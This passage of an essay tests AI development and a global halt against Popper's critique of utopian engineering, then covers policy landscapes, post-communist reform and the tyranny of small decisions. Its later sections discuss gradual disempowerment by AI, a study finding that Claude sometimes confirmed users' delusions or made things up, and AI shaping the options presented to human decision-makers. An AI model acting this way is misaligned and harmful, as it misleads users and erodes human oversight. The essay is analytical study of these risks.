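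Popper asked reformers to use direct means. A grant to a cancer laboratory is direct, whereas building a machine that outperforms people at most work, in the hope that it will then cure cancer, is indirect. This objection to building AGI is weaker the more patients gain along the way. If existing models already help researchers find drugs, developers are partly fighting disease directly, but the objection still applies to benefits that depend on a superintelligence nobody has built.

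Critics can also reply that a project may transform the whole of society without any plan to do so. Car makers had no plan for suburbs or out-of-town shopping centres, but towns changed to suit cars. Without a blueprint, much of Popper's reason to expect violence no longer applies. His point that it is hard to learn from many changes made at once still applies, since AI may change schools, courts, offices and newspapers at the same time. The lack of a blueprint also gives critics less to examine before the changes begin.

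Competition prevents any one company from dictating the outcome, but it makes stopping harder for all of them. Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. Popper's piecemeal engineer has to be able to stop when a reform goes wrong, and by their own account the companies can't yet be sure of doing so.

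### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has offered what looks like a piecemeal alternative. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and proposed very capable systems that would address particular problems, work within limits, and stay under human control. His three examples were an AI companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis, and cheap clean energy.

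Diagnosis fits Popper's rule well. Missed illnesses are a concrete evil, and researchers can check a diagnosis against the illness the patient turned out to have. In 2025 Microsoft tested a diagnostic system on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. At its best setting, the system diagnosed about 85 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a group of doctors who had to work without colleagues or reference books.

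However, the system achieved this by organising the work of a general-purpose model from OpenAI, of which Microsoft owned about 27 per cent after the 2025 restructuring. A product for one purpose may therefore depend on someone else's attempt to build AGI. Suleyman's companion for everyone isn't limited to one problem either, because people would bring it all their problems. His proposal narrows what the products are for and puts more weight on control. But if the underlying models remain general, the proposal changes the scope of the enterprise much less than its name suggests.

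### The same tests for a global halt

Opponents of AGI may be utopians too. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the most powerful models, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2025, researchers at his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted a treaty that would cap the size of training runs, monitor AI chips and restrict research into more efficient methods. That October, many scientists and public figures signed a milder statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

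A halt would apply everywhere but would leave most of society as it is. Its supporters want to prevent an evil, human extinction, and needn't agree on an ideal society. Popper wanted international institutions to prevent war, so he wouldn't have objected to a halt just because it was worldwide. The draft treaty is more detailed than the developers' plans for society, but it is a blueprint for a single institution, and Popper accepted such blueprints.

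A temporary halt could still become a fixed goal. Under the October statement, people could lift the ban once they had met its conditions. But if nobody can study more capable systems, scientists may never reach a consensus that such systems are safe, and the ban may become permanent.

The greatest difficulty is how much power the authority would need. Inspecting data centres might not take much, since they are large and easy to find, and inspectors already visit nuclear plants without governing the countries that own them. But better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. If training a dangerous model took 10,000 chips today and the number fell by two thirds every year, about 41 would be enough after five years. The authority would then have to inspect thousands of small companies and universities, or prevent researchers from finding better methods. Restricting research would also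 weaken criticism, because some of the experts best able to show that the authority was mistaken would need its permission to work.

Torres makes a harsher charge in the Truthdig essay *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*. Torres fears that people who expect an AGI apocalypse will feel justified in using violence to stop it, and points out that some have called for policies that could make nuclear war more likely. Someone who believes everyone is about to die can justify almost any sacrifice, much as Popper's utopian can for the sake of a perfect society. The danger is real, but most supporters of a halt want an ordinary treaty, and the same reasoning can lead others to take enormous risks for a glorious future with AGI. Supporters of a halt are also trying to save people alive now, so Popper's objection to sacrificing one generation for later ones doesn't rule out their aim.

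Hardly anyone proposes reshaping people to make a halt to AI development work. Yudkowsky has suggested that biotechnology might produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment, but a halt doesn't require this.

By the six tests, building AGI is not utopian engineering in Popper's full sense. It is sweeping in scope and concentrates power, but it lacks the ideal end that leads his planners to violence. A global halt is less sweeping, but it too does worst on the test of power.

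| Test | Building AGI | A global halt |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Met: the developers expect it to change nearly every institution | Mostly not met: it restricts one technology, though everywhere |
| Fixed ideal end | Not met for society, though the commitment to build AGI has been hard to shift | Not met, unless a temporary ban becomes permanent |
| Plan for the path | Met for the technology, hardly at all for society | Met, but only for a single institution |
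| Concentrated power | Largely met, against the developers' stated aims | Met by design, and more so as training needs fewer chips |
| Weakened criticism | Partly met, through secrecy and talk of inevitability | Partly met if the authority restricts research |
| Reshaping people | Not met as a policy, though people may have little choice about adapting | Not met |

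## Whether step-by-step improvement gets stuck

A reformer who changes one policy at a time, and keeps only the changes that help, will eventually run out of helpful changes. She has then reached a local optimum, an arrangement that no single small change improves, although a very different one may be better. How often reformers get stuck this way depends on how strongly policies affect one another.

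### Three policies and two peaks

Suppose a government is considering three measures for people out of work: higher benefits, retraining courses, and job offices that introduce people to employers. Each code in the table lists the measures in that order, with 1 for adopted and 0 for not adopted, so 100 means higher benefits alone. Each combination has a value, and higher values are better.

| Combination | Value | Best single change |
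|---|---|---|
| 000 | 4 | to 100 |
| 100 | 5 | none |
| 010 | 3 | to 011 |
| 001 | 3 | to 011 |
| 110 | 3 | to 111 |
| 101 | 4 | to 111 |
| 011 | 6 | to 111 |
| 111 | 9 | none |

Retraining alone wastes money here because nobody helps the trainees find an employer, and job offices alone have few skilled people to offer. The two work well together, and they work best when higher benefits let people finish their courses.

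A reformer who starts at 000 finds that only higher benefits help, so she adopts them and reaches 5. She stops there, because adding retraining would lower the value to 3, and adding job offices or cutting benefits would lower it to 4. Reformers at 010 or 001 start from a lower value than she does, but if they always make the change that helps most, they go to 011 and then to 111, which is worth 9. A reformer at 010 who instead took the first improvement she noticed might drop retraining, reach 000 and end up at 5.

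A government stuck at 100 can escape by adopting retraining and job offices together, which raises the value to 9. Three policies form only three pairs, but ten form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so someone needs a good idea of which policies belong together. The government can also accept a temporary loss by opening job offices first, which lowers the value to 4 until the courses are ready. Or different regions can start from different combinations. Steepest improvement leads to 9 from six of the eight combinations. If two regions start at random, both get stuck only one time in sixteen, and otherwise a stuck region can copy the other.

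What counts as a single change also depends on how people describe the policies. An official who thinks of courses and job offices as one programme is only one step from 111. A group whose members see the options differently is therefore less likely to get stuck than one official, but its members may also want different things. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) says that diverse societies may see more but disagree about what to look for.

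Biologists have studied how common such traps are. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025) credits the standard model, called NK, to Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger, who proposed it in the late 1980s to study evolution. N is the number of genes, or here policies, and K is the number of others that affect what each one contributes. If K is 0, no policy affects any other, so there is only one peak, and a reformer who makes one improvement at a time always reaches it. If K is N − 1, each policy's contribution depends on all the others and the values are completely random.

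A combination is a local optimum if it is better than all N combinations that differ from it by one policy. In a random landscape, the combination and its N neighbours are equally likely to be the best of the group, so each combination has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a local optimum. There are 2^N combinations, so the average number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1), the formula in *Local Optima Networks* (2014). That is 2 for three policies, as in the example, about 93 for ten, and almost 50,000 for twenty.

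Real policies are probably somewhere between these extremes. A random landscape would be at least as bad for a planner as for a piecemeal reformer, because he couldn't use the arrangements he knew about to predict how well others would work. With ten policies, he would have to try all 1,024 combinations to be sure of finding the best.

### Changing several things at once

Alexander uses the landscape to argue against Popper. On a narrow reading, the piecemeal engineer looks for the best policy on one problem at a time. On a more generous reading, she adjusts several policies slightly, as long as the overall result is an improvement. In either case, Alexander thinks, she will usually end up at a local optimum far below the best one. Under his multifaceted social engineering, things may get worse for a while. He compares it to looking over everything in a supermarket before choosing the ingredients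 for a dish.

His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s and the reforms of Clement Attlee's Labour government in Britain after 1945. Roosevelt and Attlee each had a vision of the society they wanted, but neither planned every detail or tried to rebuild everything. Alexander thinks a crisis helps because people who have lost a lot become willing to support sweeping change. He distinguishes this from what Naomi Klein describes in *The Shock Doctrine*, where politicians use a crisis to push through changes that most people don't want. He points out that voters were enthusiastic about both the New Deal and Attlee's reforms.

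These cases show that a democracy can make several large changes at once. They are weaker evidence that it has to accept a loss before things improve, since it is hard to find a period when the National Health Service made British health care worse. Attlee's ministers also had experience to draw on, because British governments had run national insurance since 1911 and had organised hospitals centrally during the war. Roosevelt tried many things, and some failed. The Supreme Court struck down his system of industrial codes in 1935, but the old-age pensions that Congress created the same year are still running. A package whose parts can be dropped separately is fairly close to what Popper wanted.

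Where a reform does require a temporary loss, it matters who bears the loss and for how long. In the example, a fall from 5 to 4 might mean that some unemployed people get less help for two years. Few would object if the same people benefit from the later rise to 9. But Popper's objection to sacrificing one generation for the next applies to Alexander's method if the loss lasts for a generation.

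### What anyone can know about distant arrangements

Lindblom admitted in his 1959 article that his method could get stuck, because officials may overlook excellent policies simply because no chain of earlier steps suggests them. He added that more sophisticated methods would also continue to produce foolish policies. To jump directly to a better arrangement, officials would need to know what it is.

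The philosopher Gerald Gaus developed this point in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). In a reply to his critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a society that runs public goods, private goods, incomes and employment each by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which allows 81 possible arrangements. At present, officials decide on public goods and markets determine the rest. A certain kind of socialist gives this arrangement a score of 50. In her ideal, which scores 100, people vote on everything except private goods.

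She could begin by putting public goods to a vote. That would make the society more like her ideal, but the rich might dominate the voting, and the justice score could fall to 40. Or she could let officials set incomes, which might raise the score to 60 but would hand power to an expert elite, taking society further from self-government. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice". The more institutions there are, and the more they affect one another, the more certain it is that reformers will face it.

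Gaus asks how anyone can be sure that the ideal deserves 100 when nobody has seen how it would work. People who got halfway there would almost certainly revise their opinion of it, and they might find that they had already passed the best arrangement. As a Niskanen Center review explains, Gaus accepts that a reformer who always goes uphill may get stranded, but he thinks going uphill is still better than setting out for a peak she can't see.

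How convincing this is depends on what happens if she is wrong. Suppose the government stuck at 100 would need two years at a value of 4 to find out whether 111 really is worth 9. Over ten years, success gives a total of 80, compared with 50 for staying put. If the government can return to 5 after a failure, its total is 48, so the attempt is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above about 6 per cent. If it can't go back and stays at 4, its total is 40, and the chance has to be above 25 per cent. Gaus's argument is therefore much stronger against journeys that are long or hard to reverse.

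Knowledge of an arrangement also depends on more than its distance, because what is distant for one country may be ordinary life in another. A British minister can go to Sweden to see how its unemployment insurance works. Gaus could reply that it might work differently alongside British institutions. He cites fieldwork by the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules within an institution depend heavily on one another and on local conditions, so changing one rule can produce a very different outcome. A foreign example can therefore show that an arrangement is possible without showing that it would work at home.

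### The second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster had already found a similar problem in economic theory. They considered an economy that must meet several conditions to be fully efficient, such as having no monopolies and making firms pay for the damage they do. They proved that if one condition can't be met, meeting all the others is in general no longer the best policy. An economy that meets more of the conditions may even be worse than one that meets fewer.

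A monopoly might make 40 tonnes of a chemical a year where competing firms would make 80. If the extra 40 tonnes were worth an average of £20 a tonne more to buyers than they cost to make, breaking up the monopoly would seem to gain society £800 a year. But the monopoly, though bad in itself, also limits pollution by producing less. If each tonne does £40 of damage to a river and nobody has to pay for it, the extra output does £1,600 of damage, and the breakup leaves society £800 a year worse off.

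A government that removes one evil while leaving others in place can make matters worse, however real the evil was. This is a problem for Popper, and equally for anyone who uses an ideal society as a checklist, since ticking one more item doesn't guarantee an improvement. A planner could avoid the problem only by meeting every condition of the ideal at once, which would require knowing them all and having the power to impose them.

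The theory of second best is a stronger objection to Popper's choice of target than to his method. He would have advised a government that broke up a polluting monopoly to measure the pollution in the river afterwards. The government would then discover its mistake and could charge firms for the damage. Lipsey himself later argued that economists can still give useful advice on single reforms if they study the particular case instead of relying on general rules.

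Bendor (1995) examined Lindblom's claims mathematically in *A Model of Muddling Through*. He began with the less controversial ones, that it helps to return to the same problem repeatedly and to have several decision-makers working on it. Both claims hold if policies in different areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. If an official has a 20 per cent chance of finding an improvement each time she tries, and keeps only improvements, five attempts give her a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one.

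With other kinds of conflict, the same habits can do harm. Suppose a housing department and a transport department each keep taking steps that improve their own results by 3 and worsen the other's by 4. Each step looks like a success to the department that takes it but lowers the combined result by 1, and more attempts and more departments only lower it faster. Bendor found the case for small steps, Lindblom's best-known claim, even weaker. Small steps can be a good way to search, but Lindblom's argument needed further assumptions about how policies interact, which he had never stated.

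### The jump out of communism

After 1989, the countries giving up communism could at least see that a system very different from their own worked, because Western Europeans were living in it. But no country had ever moved to that system from a planned economy.

Many economists thought that small steps had already failed. Hungary and Yugoslavia had spent decades reforming their planned economies bit by bit and were still much poorer than Austria. Advocates of rapid reform, or shock therapy, argued that partial reforms gave the people who benefited from the old system time to organise against change. They also thought each reform depended on the others. Freeing prices does little good if state monopolies then set them, and managers have little reason to respond to prices if the government always rescues their factory. In January 1990 Poland freed most prices, opened its trade and cut subsidies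 almost at once, and in January 1992 Russia began a similar programme.

The American economist Peter Murrell thought the reformers were repeating the utopian planner's mistake. In *What is Shock Therapy?*, Murrell (1993) writes that their approach "would surely earn" Popper's label of utopian engineering, because they laid out a long sequence of measures in advance, with each step depending on the others. The economists David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs, for example, wanted most of Poland's state firms in private hands within four years. They wanted experts to manage this without involving politicians or trade unions, although the unions had helped bring down communism.

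Murrell's own case for gradual reform is partly that it preserves knowledge. In *An Antidote to Shock Therapy*, he argues that much of a firm's knowledge exists only in the routines of people who work together, so breaking up the firm destroys that knowledge even if every worker is still there. He wanted governments to phase out the old institutions slowly and focus on helping new private firms grow. In *Conservative Political Philosophy and the Strategy of Economic Transition*, he complains that economists study the best end point and seldom ask which problem to solve first.

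Murrell found some evidence in Poland that the plan wasn't working as intended. By June 1991 the government had privatised six state companies by its preferred methods, while workers and managers had acquired a hundred through buyouts, which the radical reformers had disparaged. His most dramatic case was East Germany, which received West German laws, money and markets almost overnight. He called the result Europe's largest economic disaster since the war. But East German wages were also converted one-to-one into West German marks and then rose quickly, so many firms couldn't afford their workers. That makes it hard to say how much of the collapse was due to the speed of the change.

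The label "utopian" only partly fits Poland. Its reformers copied a kind of society that already existed, and voters could remove them. In 1993 voters returned former communists to power, who slowed the reforms but didn't reverse them.

### What Popper told the Russians

Popper was in his late eighties when the Soviet Union began to fall apart, and he applied his theory to it in an interview with George Urban in January 1991. He recommended slow change, tested at every step. He said the state should first create a legal framework for a market, borrowing partly from Western models but trying out almost every article and adapting it to Russian traditions and public opinion. He laughed at the opening of a stock exchange in a country with hardly any private companies, and called the Soviet plan to reform the economy in 500 days ridiculous.

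Popper wanted the old factories to keep running until nobody would buy their products, which he thought might take half a century. He also predicted that some people would make fortunes out of Russian poverty and escape abroad with the money. Urban asked whether Western pressure for a quick break with socialism was itself holistic, utopian planning. Popper agreed, two years before Murrell said much the same.

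A year later, Popper (1992) repeated the point about law in *The Communist Road to Self-Enslavement*, a lecture given in New Orleans on 4 January, two days after Russia freed most of its prices. He said that no amount of economic planning by the state could help the former Soviet republics, and that they had to build the rule of law "from scratch" because a free market was impossible without it. He didn't say how quickly to free prices or sell factories. He had always allowed blueprints for single institutions, and in the interview he had described how to test a new legal system as it was built, so this plan need not count as the kind of large blueprint he opposed.

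Popper was right about what Russia lacked and about the fortunes, but his advice was less helpful about what the government should do that winter. The economist Oleg Bogomolov wrote in *Is Russia Threatened with Hyperinflation?* that the government had neither the time nor a real opportunity to choose a better order of reforms, because the central controls were already breaking up. Popper's gradual path required a state that could keep factories running for fifty years, and Russia's could no longer make them deliver to one another.

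### China's two prices

China had such a government. From the early 1980s, it let many state firms sell on two tracks. A steelworks still had to deliver a fixed quota at the planned price, but could sell anything beyond that at whatever price it could get. Suppose the quota is 100 tonnes at 600 yuan a tonne and the market price is 1,000. The steelworks will make an extra tonne if it costs 800 yuan to make but not if it costs 1,100, just as it would in an ordinary market. The customers who relied on the plan still get their 100 tonnes at 600 yuan a tonne.

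Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland explained in *Reform without Losers* (2000) that this makes reform easier because, as long as the government enforces the quotas, people keep what the plan gave them and anything beyond that is a gain. In terms of the landscape, China found a way to a distant peak without crossing a valley. As the economy grew, the planned part became less important. Market prices covered about 3 per cent of retail sales in 1978 and nearly 90 per cent by the mid-1990s.

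Some people did lose. Officials who could buy goods at low planned prices resold them at market prices, and anger at this corruption helped bring protesters to Tiananmen Square in 1989. The method also fails if the government can't enforce the quotas. When the Soviet Union freed some sellers and buyers in the late 1980s, suppliers diverted materials from state factories to customers who could pay more, and the factories ran short.

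McInnes reports in *Popper's Return Engagement* (2002) that three Chinese scholars at a 1987 conference in Wuhan told their leaders that they had given up utopian engineering for Popper's piecemeal kind. The scholars didn't mention what he had written about closed societies. China is good evidence that gradual reform can transform an economy, and it shows that a government can learn from small steps without letting people vote it out. It is less clear that Russia could have done the same. Sachs and Wing Thye Woo pointed out in 1994 that about 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in farming when the reforms began, so new firms could grow by hiring peasants. Most Soviet workers already had jobs in state industry or services, which had to shrink before new firms could hire them.

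### Comparing the countries

Poland's output fell by nearly a fifth in two years but had passed its 1989 level by 1996. Russia's fell by about 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998. Both countries had tried shock therapy, so economists studied larger groups of countries to find out how the speed of reform affected output.

In *The Evolution of Output in Transition Economies*, Andrew Berg and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (1999) compared 26 countries between 1990 and 1996 and found that market reforms explained more of the differences in performance than starting conditions did, which favours the radicals. In the same year, Berta Heybey and Murrell looked at the first four years of reform in *The Relationship between Economic Growth and the Speed of Liberalization During Transition*. They found that starting conditions mattered more than speed, and that growth seemed to affect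 reform as well as the other way round. They also pointed out that earlier researchers had often measured how much a country had reformed rather than how fast it was reforming. Later, Sergio Godoy and Joseph Stiglitz (2006) found that countries that privatised faster tended to grow more slowly, and that good legal institutions mattered a great deal, which fits Popper's emphasis on institutions.

Jan Babecký and Nauro Campos collected more than 300 estimates from 43 such studies in *Does Reform Work?* (2011). About a third showed that reform significantly helped growth, a third that it significantly hurt growth, and a third no clear effect. Babecký and Tomáš Havránek (2014) then reviewed 60 studies of 26 countries and found that timing explained some of the disagreement. On average, reforms reduced growth in the short run and raised it strongly in the long run. That looks like a valley with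 a higher peak beyond it, though it doesn't show that crossing quickly is better than crossing slowly.

The countries didn't choose how fast to reform at random, which affects all of these results. Imagine 12 countries near Western Europe that grow by 4 per cent a year however they reform, and 12 distant ones that don't grow at all. If nine of the near countries and three of the distant ones reform quickly, the quick reformers will grow by 3 per cent on average and the slow ones by 1 per cent, even though speed has no effect. Researchers can adjust for distance and other differences they can measure, but it is harder to adjust for how well a state works or whether its people expect to join the European Union. And many slow reformers were slow because their governments couldn't agree on what to do, not because they were following advice from Murrell or anyone else.

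Karsten Staehr (2005) studied which reforms 25 countries had combined. Freeing prices and selling small businesses were associated with faster growth even without deeper reforms, but selling large firms without supporting reforms was associated with slower growth. This is roughly what one would expect from Lipsey and Lancaster. Some steps were safe to take alone, while others did harm until supporting reforms were in place, and a reformer couldn't have told which were which from the pace of reform alone.

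Reforms could also get stuck because some people wanted them to stop partway. In *Winners Take All* (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman argued that the main obstacle was often the people who had gained most from the first steps. A manager who could buy oil at a low controlled price and sell it abroad at the world price had a strong reason to oppose freeing the domestic price. Hellman found that reform went furthest where governments were most exposed to elections, perhaps because voters hurt by a half-finished reform could vote against the people profiting from it. Shock therapists had instead wanted to protect reformers from voters, who would suffer first and might rebel. Self-selection is a problem for Hellman's finding too, since the more democratic countries were also mostly closer to Western Europe.

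## Outcomes nobody chose

A reformer at a local optimum has at least improved things on the way there. But a series of small steps can also leave people worse off, even when everyone who took one had a good reason. The American economist Alfred Kahn described this in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His best-known example was the train to Ithaca, New York, where he taught.

### The train to Ithaca

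In the 1950s the train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weather, as Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. The line lost money, and the railway closed it in May 1959. Commuters were dismayed, although their own choices had led to the closure. They had decided how to travel one journey at a time, and nobody had asked them whether the town should have a railway. Kahn wrote that the consumer can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses.

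Suppose, for example, that 1,000 residents would each pay $10 a year, on top of any fares, to have a train available on days when snow closes the roads. Keeping the line is then worth an extra $10,000 a year to them. The line loses $8,000 a year, so the town would gain $2,000 a year by keeping it. But the railway counts only ticket sales, so it closes the line. A resident who bought $10 worth of tickets he didn't need would cover only $10 of the $8,000 loss, and the line would still close. A tax of $8 each would keep the train running and leave every resident $2 better off.

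No railway can levy that tax. Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* generalizes that markets offer people small decisions and only a government can put the big decision to voters. It adds that governments often fail to do so because of special interests or a lack of foresight.

Complaints after a closure don't prove it was a mistake. If each resident would pay only $7, the train would be worth $7,000 a year to them but cost $8,000, so the railway would be right to close it. Residents might complain just as loudly, and ticket sales could be the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to ask residents what the service is worth to them, and they have to answer honestly.

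### Half the marshes

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982), the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to nature. He wrote that almost 50 per cent of the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. Nobody had planned this loss. Landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one by one, and nobody considered how much marsh to keep. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes, which is plausible, though he cited no poll.

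He explained the decline of the Florida Everglades in the same way, as the combined effect of many separate decisions to add a canal, a road, a retirement village or a well. That example is less convincing because much of the damage came from one large plan, the system of canals and levees that Congress authorised for southern Florida in 1948.

The marshes also differ from the railway in who bears the loss. In Ithaca, the people who made the small decisions were largely the people who lost the train. A developer who fills in a marsh keeps the profit, while the fishermen and neighbours who relied on the marsh bear most of the loss. The developer may not have wanted half the marshes to disappear, but has a reason to oppose any rule that would prevent such losses.

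Small steps can add up badly for three reasons. One is that nobody decides on the total. If 500 landowners each apply to fill a tenth of one per cent of a marsh, an official can truthfully say that each project hardly matters, but approving them all will destroy half the marsh.

People also get used to each loss and judge the next one by what remains. Suppose an official approves any project that destroys no more than 1 per cent of the remaining marsh. After 69 projects at that limit, half of the original marsh is gone, and the official has never broken her rule. Someone who moved to the coast last year may think the marsh has always been that size.

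Finally, early steps can make it more expensive to go back. Once the Ithaca line has closed, the railway may sell the land and take up the track. If rebuilding would add $5,000 a year in interest to the original loss of $8,000, the train would cost the town $13,000 a year but still be worth only $10,000. Residents would then be right to vote against reopening the line, even if they would have been right to vote to keep it.

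### Why remedial policy is exposed

Popper's reformer starts from people who are suffering and can say so. When an official approves development on the three-hundredth tract of marsh, hardly anyone is worse off than the day before, so there is no evil to report. Lindblom expected other groups to speak up for whatever officials had neglected, as the toll-road authorities did in his example of the President's highways. But a commuter who will want a train that no longer runs, in a snowstorm five years from now, has no particular reason to attend a meeting about it today.

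Serial policy-making has a similar weakness, because it relies on people noticing omissions later. People who have got used to a loss notice it late or not at all, and by the time they do, a remedy may no longer be worthwhile.

A government busy responding to the most noticeable problems may also miss slow changes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that advanced AI will make this worse. If AI systems quickly direct money and attention to the most visible problems, human deliberation will look slow and expensive. Institutions will then hand more decisions to AI, and people will lose the practice they need to challenge those decisions. Any of these steps might not happen. For instance, a scandal over a faulty system might lead a ministry to bring back its human staff.

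### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known account of such a process in AI is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). They argue that people could lose their influence through ordinary improvements in AI, without any system seizing control. Most earlier writing on the dangers of AI was about such a seizure.

They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed people to run them. AI could remove that need, and they think voting and buying would then have much less effect.

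A firm replaces its accountants with software because it does the work better and more cheaply. Its customers pay lower prices, and most are pleased. If nearly all firms replace workers in nearly all jobs, people earn a smaller share of total income, so their spending has less influence on what firms produce. They also can't pressure an employer by going on strike.

AI could produce most of the songs, news and arguments people encounter, and perhaps provide much of their companionship. In the past, an ideology that left its followers unable to work tended to die out with them. If people's work is no longer needed, such ideologies can spread more easily.

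A state that taxes AI companies and uses AI in place of clerks, police and soldiers depends less on its citizens. They may still vote, but the government has lost much of its reason to listen to them between elections, and there may be no human soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

These changes reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and for content that presents human judgement as slow and unreliable. Legislators who are persuaded may then repeal the rules that kept people in charge. The changes also become harder to reverse. If students expect AI to replace doctors, fewer of them will train as doctors even before it does, and a hospital that later wants human doctors will struggle to find them.

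Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone doing something that a court or a newspaper would recognise as wrong, which makes it a particularly difficult case for a reformer who looks for evils to remove.

### Accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

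She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with fakes, made household devices easy to hack, spread surveillance and eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

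Unlike gradual disempowerment, her scenario is made up of concrete evils in Popper's sense, such as fakes, break-ins and lost jobs, which people already complain about. A piecemeal government could work on each one but would be more likely to miss how they interact. Suppose five such problems each have a one in ten chance of becoming a crisis in a given year. If they are independent, all five will become crises in the same year about once in 100,000 years. If the first instead has a 50 per cent chance of setting off the second, and so on down the chain, this will happen about once in 160 years. Five separate regulators could each report the same one in ten chance in both cases.

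Kasirzadeh therefore wants bodies that monitor particular sectors to share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. She considers the objection that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will combine, and replies that admitting this complexity helps people design better monitoring. That is a fair defence of monitoring, but a regulator also needs to know how much disruption is too much, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting those thresholds to later work.

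### Objections

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both accounts leave out politics. In them, technology changes society, every feedback loop makes things worse, and hardly anyone successfully fights back. In practice, people who dislike a change often organise, vote or go on strike against it. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account this only leads to more of it. Jedlička expects the future to branch and sometimes reverse. He thinks the greatest disruption could come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of superintelligence, much as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

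He is right that neither scenario is inevitable. How reassuring that is depends on what people notice in time. Mass lay-offs would certainly provoke resistance, but it is harder to imagine people protesting because officials accept a computer's recommendation slightly more often each year. Complaints may also fail, as they did when commuters in Ithaca lost their train.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson asks who would lose power. He argues that if people own the AI systems, they receive the income and can invest it with the help of AI. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. People with money would still decide which culture to pay for. The few dozen people who lead the main states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to stop.

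He concludes that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in power. He guesses that all of humanity is about ten times less likely to lose power despite solving alignment than to face either a misalignment catastrophe or an extreme concentration of power.

This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. It is less reassuring for most people, because Davidson accepts that those without capital or office could lose power through the same gradual process. His argument also relies on governments that protect property. Someone who lives only on investments can lose everything at once if they are stolen, while a worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living.

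Formal power can also outlast real power. British laws still need the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Parliament gained control over English kings through a civil war and a revolution, both of which were obvious at the time.

Davidson also argues directly for the piecemeal approach. An AI takeover might happen too fast for anyone to correct, but a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from better AI. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work until later. This is reasonable if the loss is visible and stays easy to reverse. The marshes were also lost gradually, but the extra time was of little use until somebody added up the losses.

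### What people can measure

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the first large-scale evidence about how AI affects people's control over their own lives. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for those that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

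Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made something up, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

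In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed.

These figures concern individuals and don't show that citizens are losing influence over governments or markets. The ratings are more relevant to remedial policy, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with greater potential to disempower them. A developer who fixes only what users complain about would therefore probably miss the problem, and one who trains a model on users' approval might make it worse.

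Measuring people's collective influence is harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control over weapons might go undetected until people have given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) offer a way to measure the loss of influence by asking which groups can settle a decision, how small those groups can be and who belongs to them.

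A committee of five, in which any three members can approve a decision, shows how this works. If all five are people, ten groups of three people can approve a decision. If AI systems then replace the members one at a time, the number of all-human groups that can do so falls to four after the first replacement, one after the second, and zero after the third. The third replacement also lets the AI systems approve decisions without any human vote. Each step replaces one member out of five, so someone who looked only at the latest step would see nothing special about the third.

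Even this count can miss a loss of influence. Moon and Boudreaux point out that AI can also gain power by shaping which options reach the human decision-makers. If the same AI system writes all three proposals that five people vote on, those people hold every seat but may have little control over the result.

### A limit on the total

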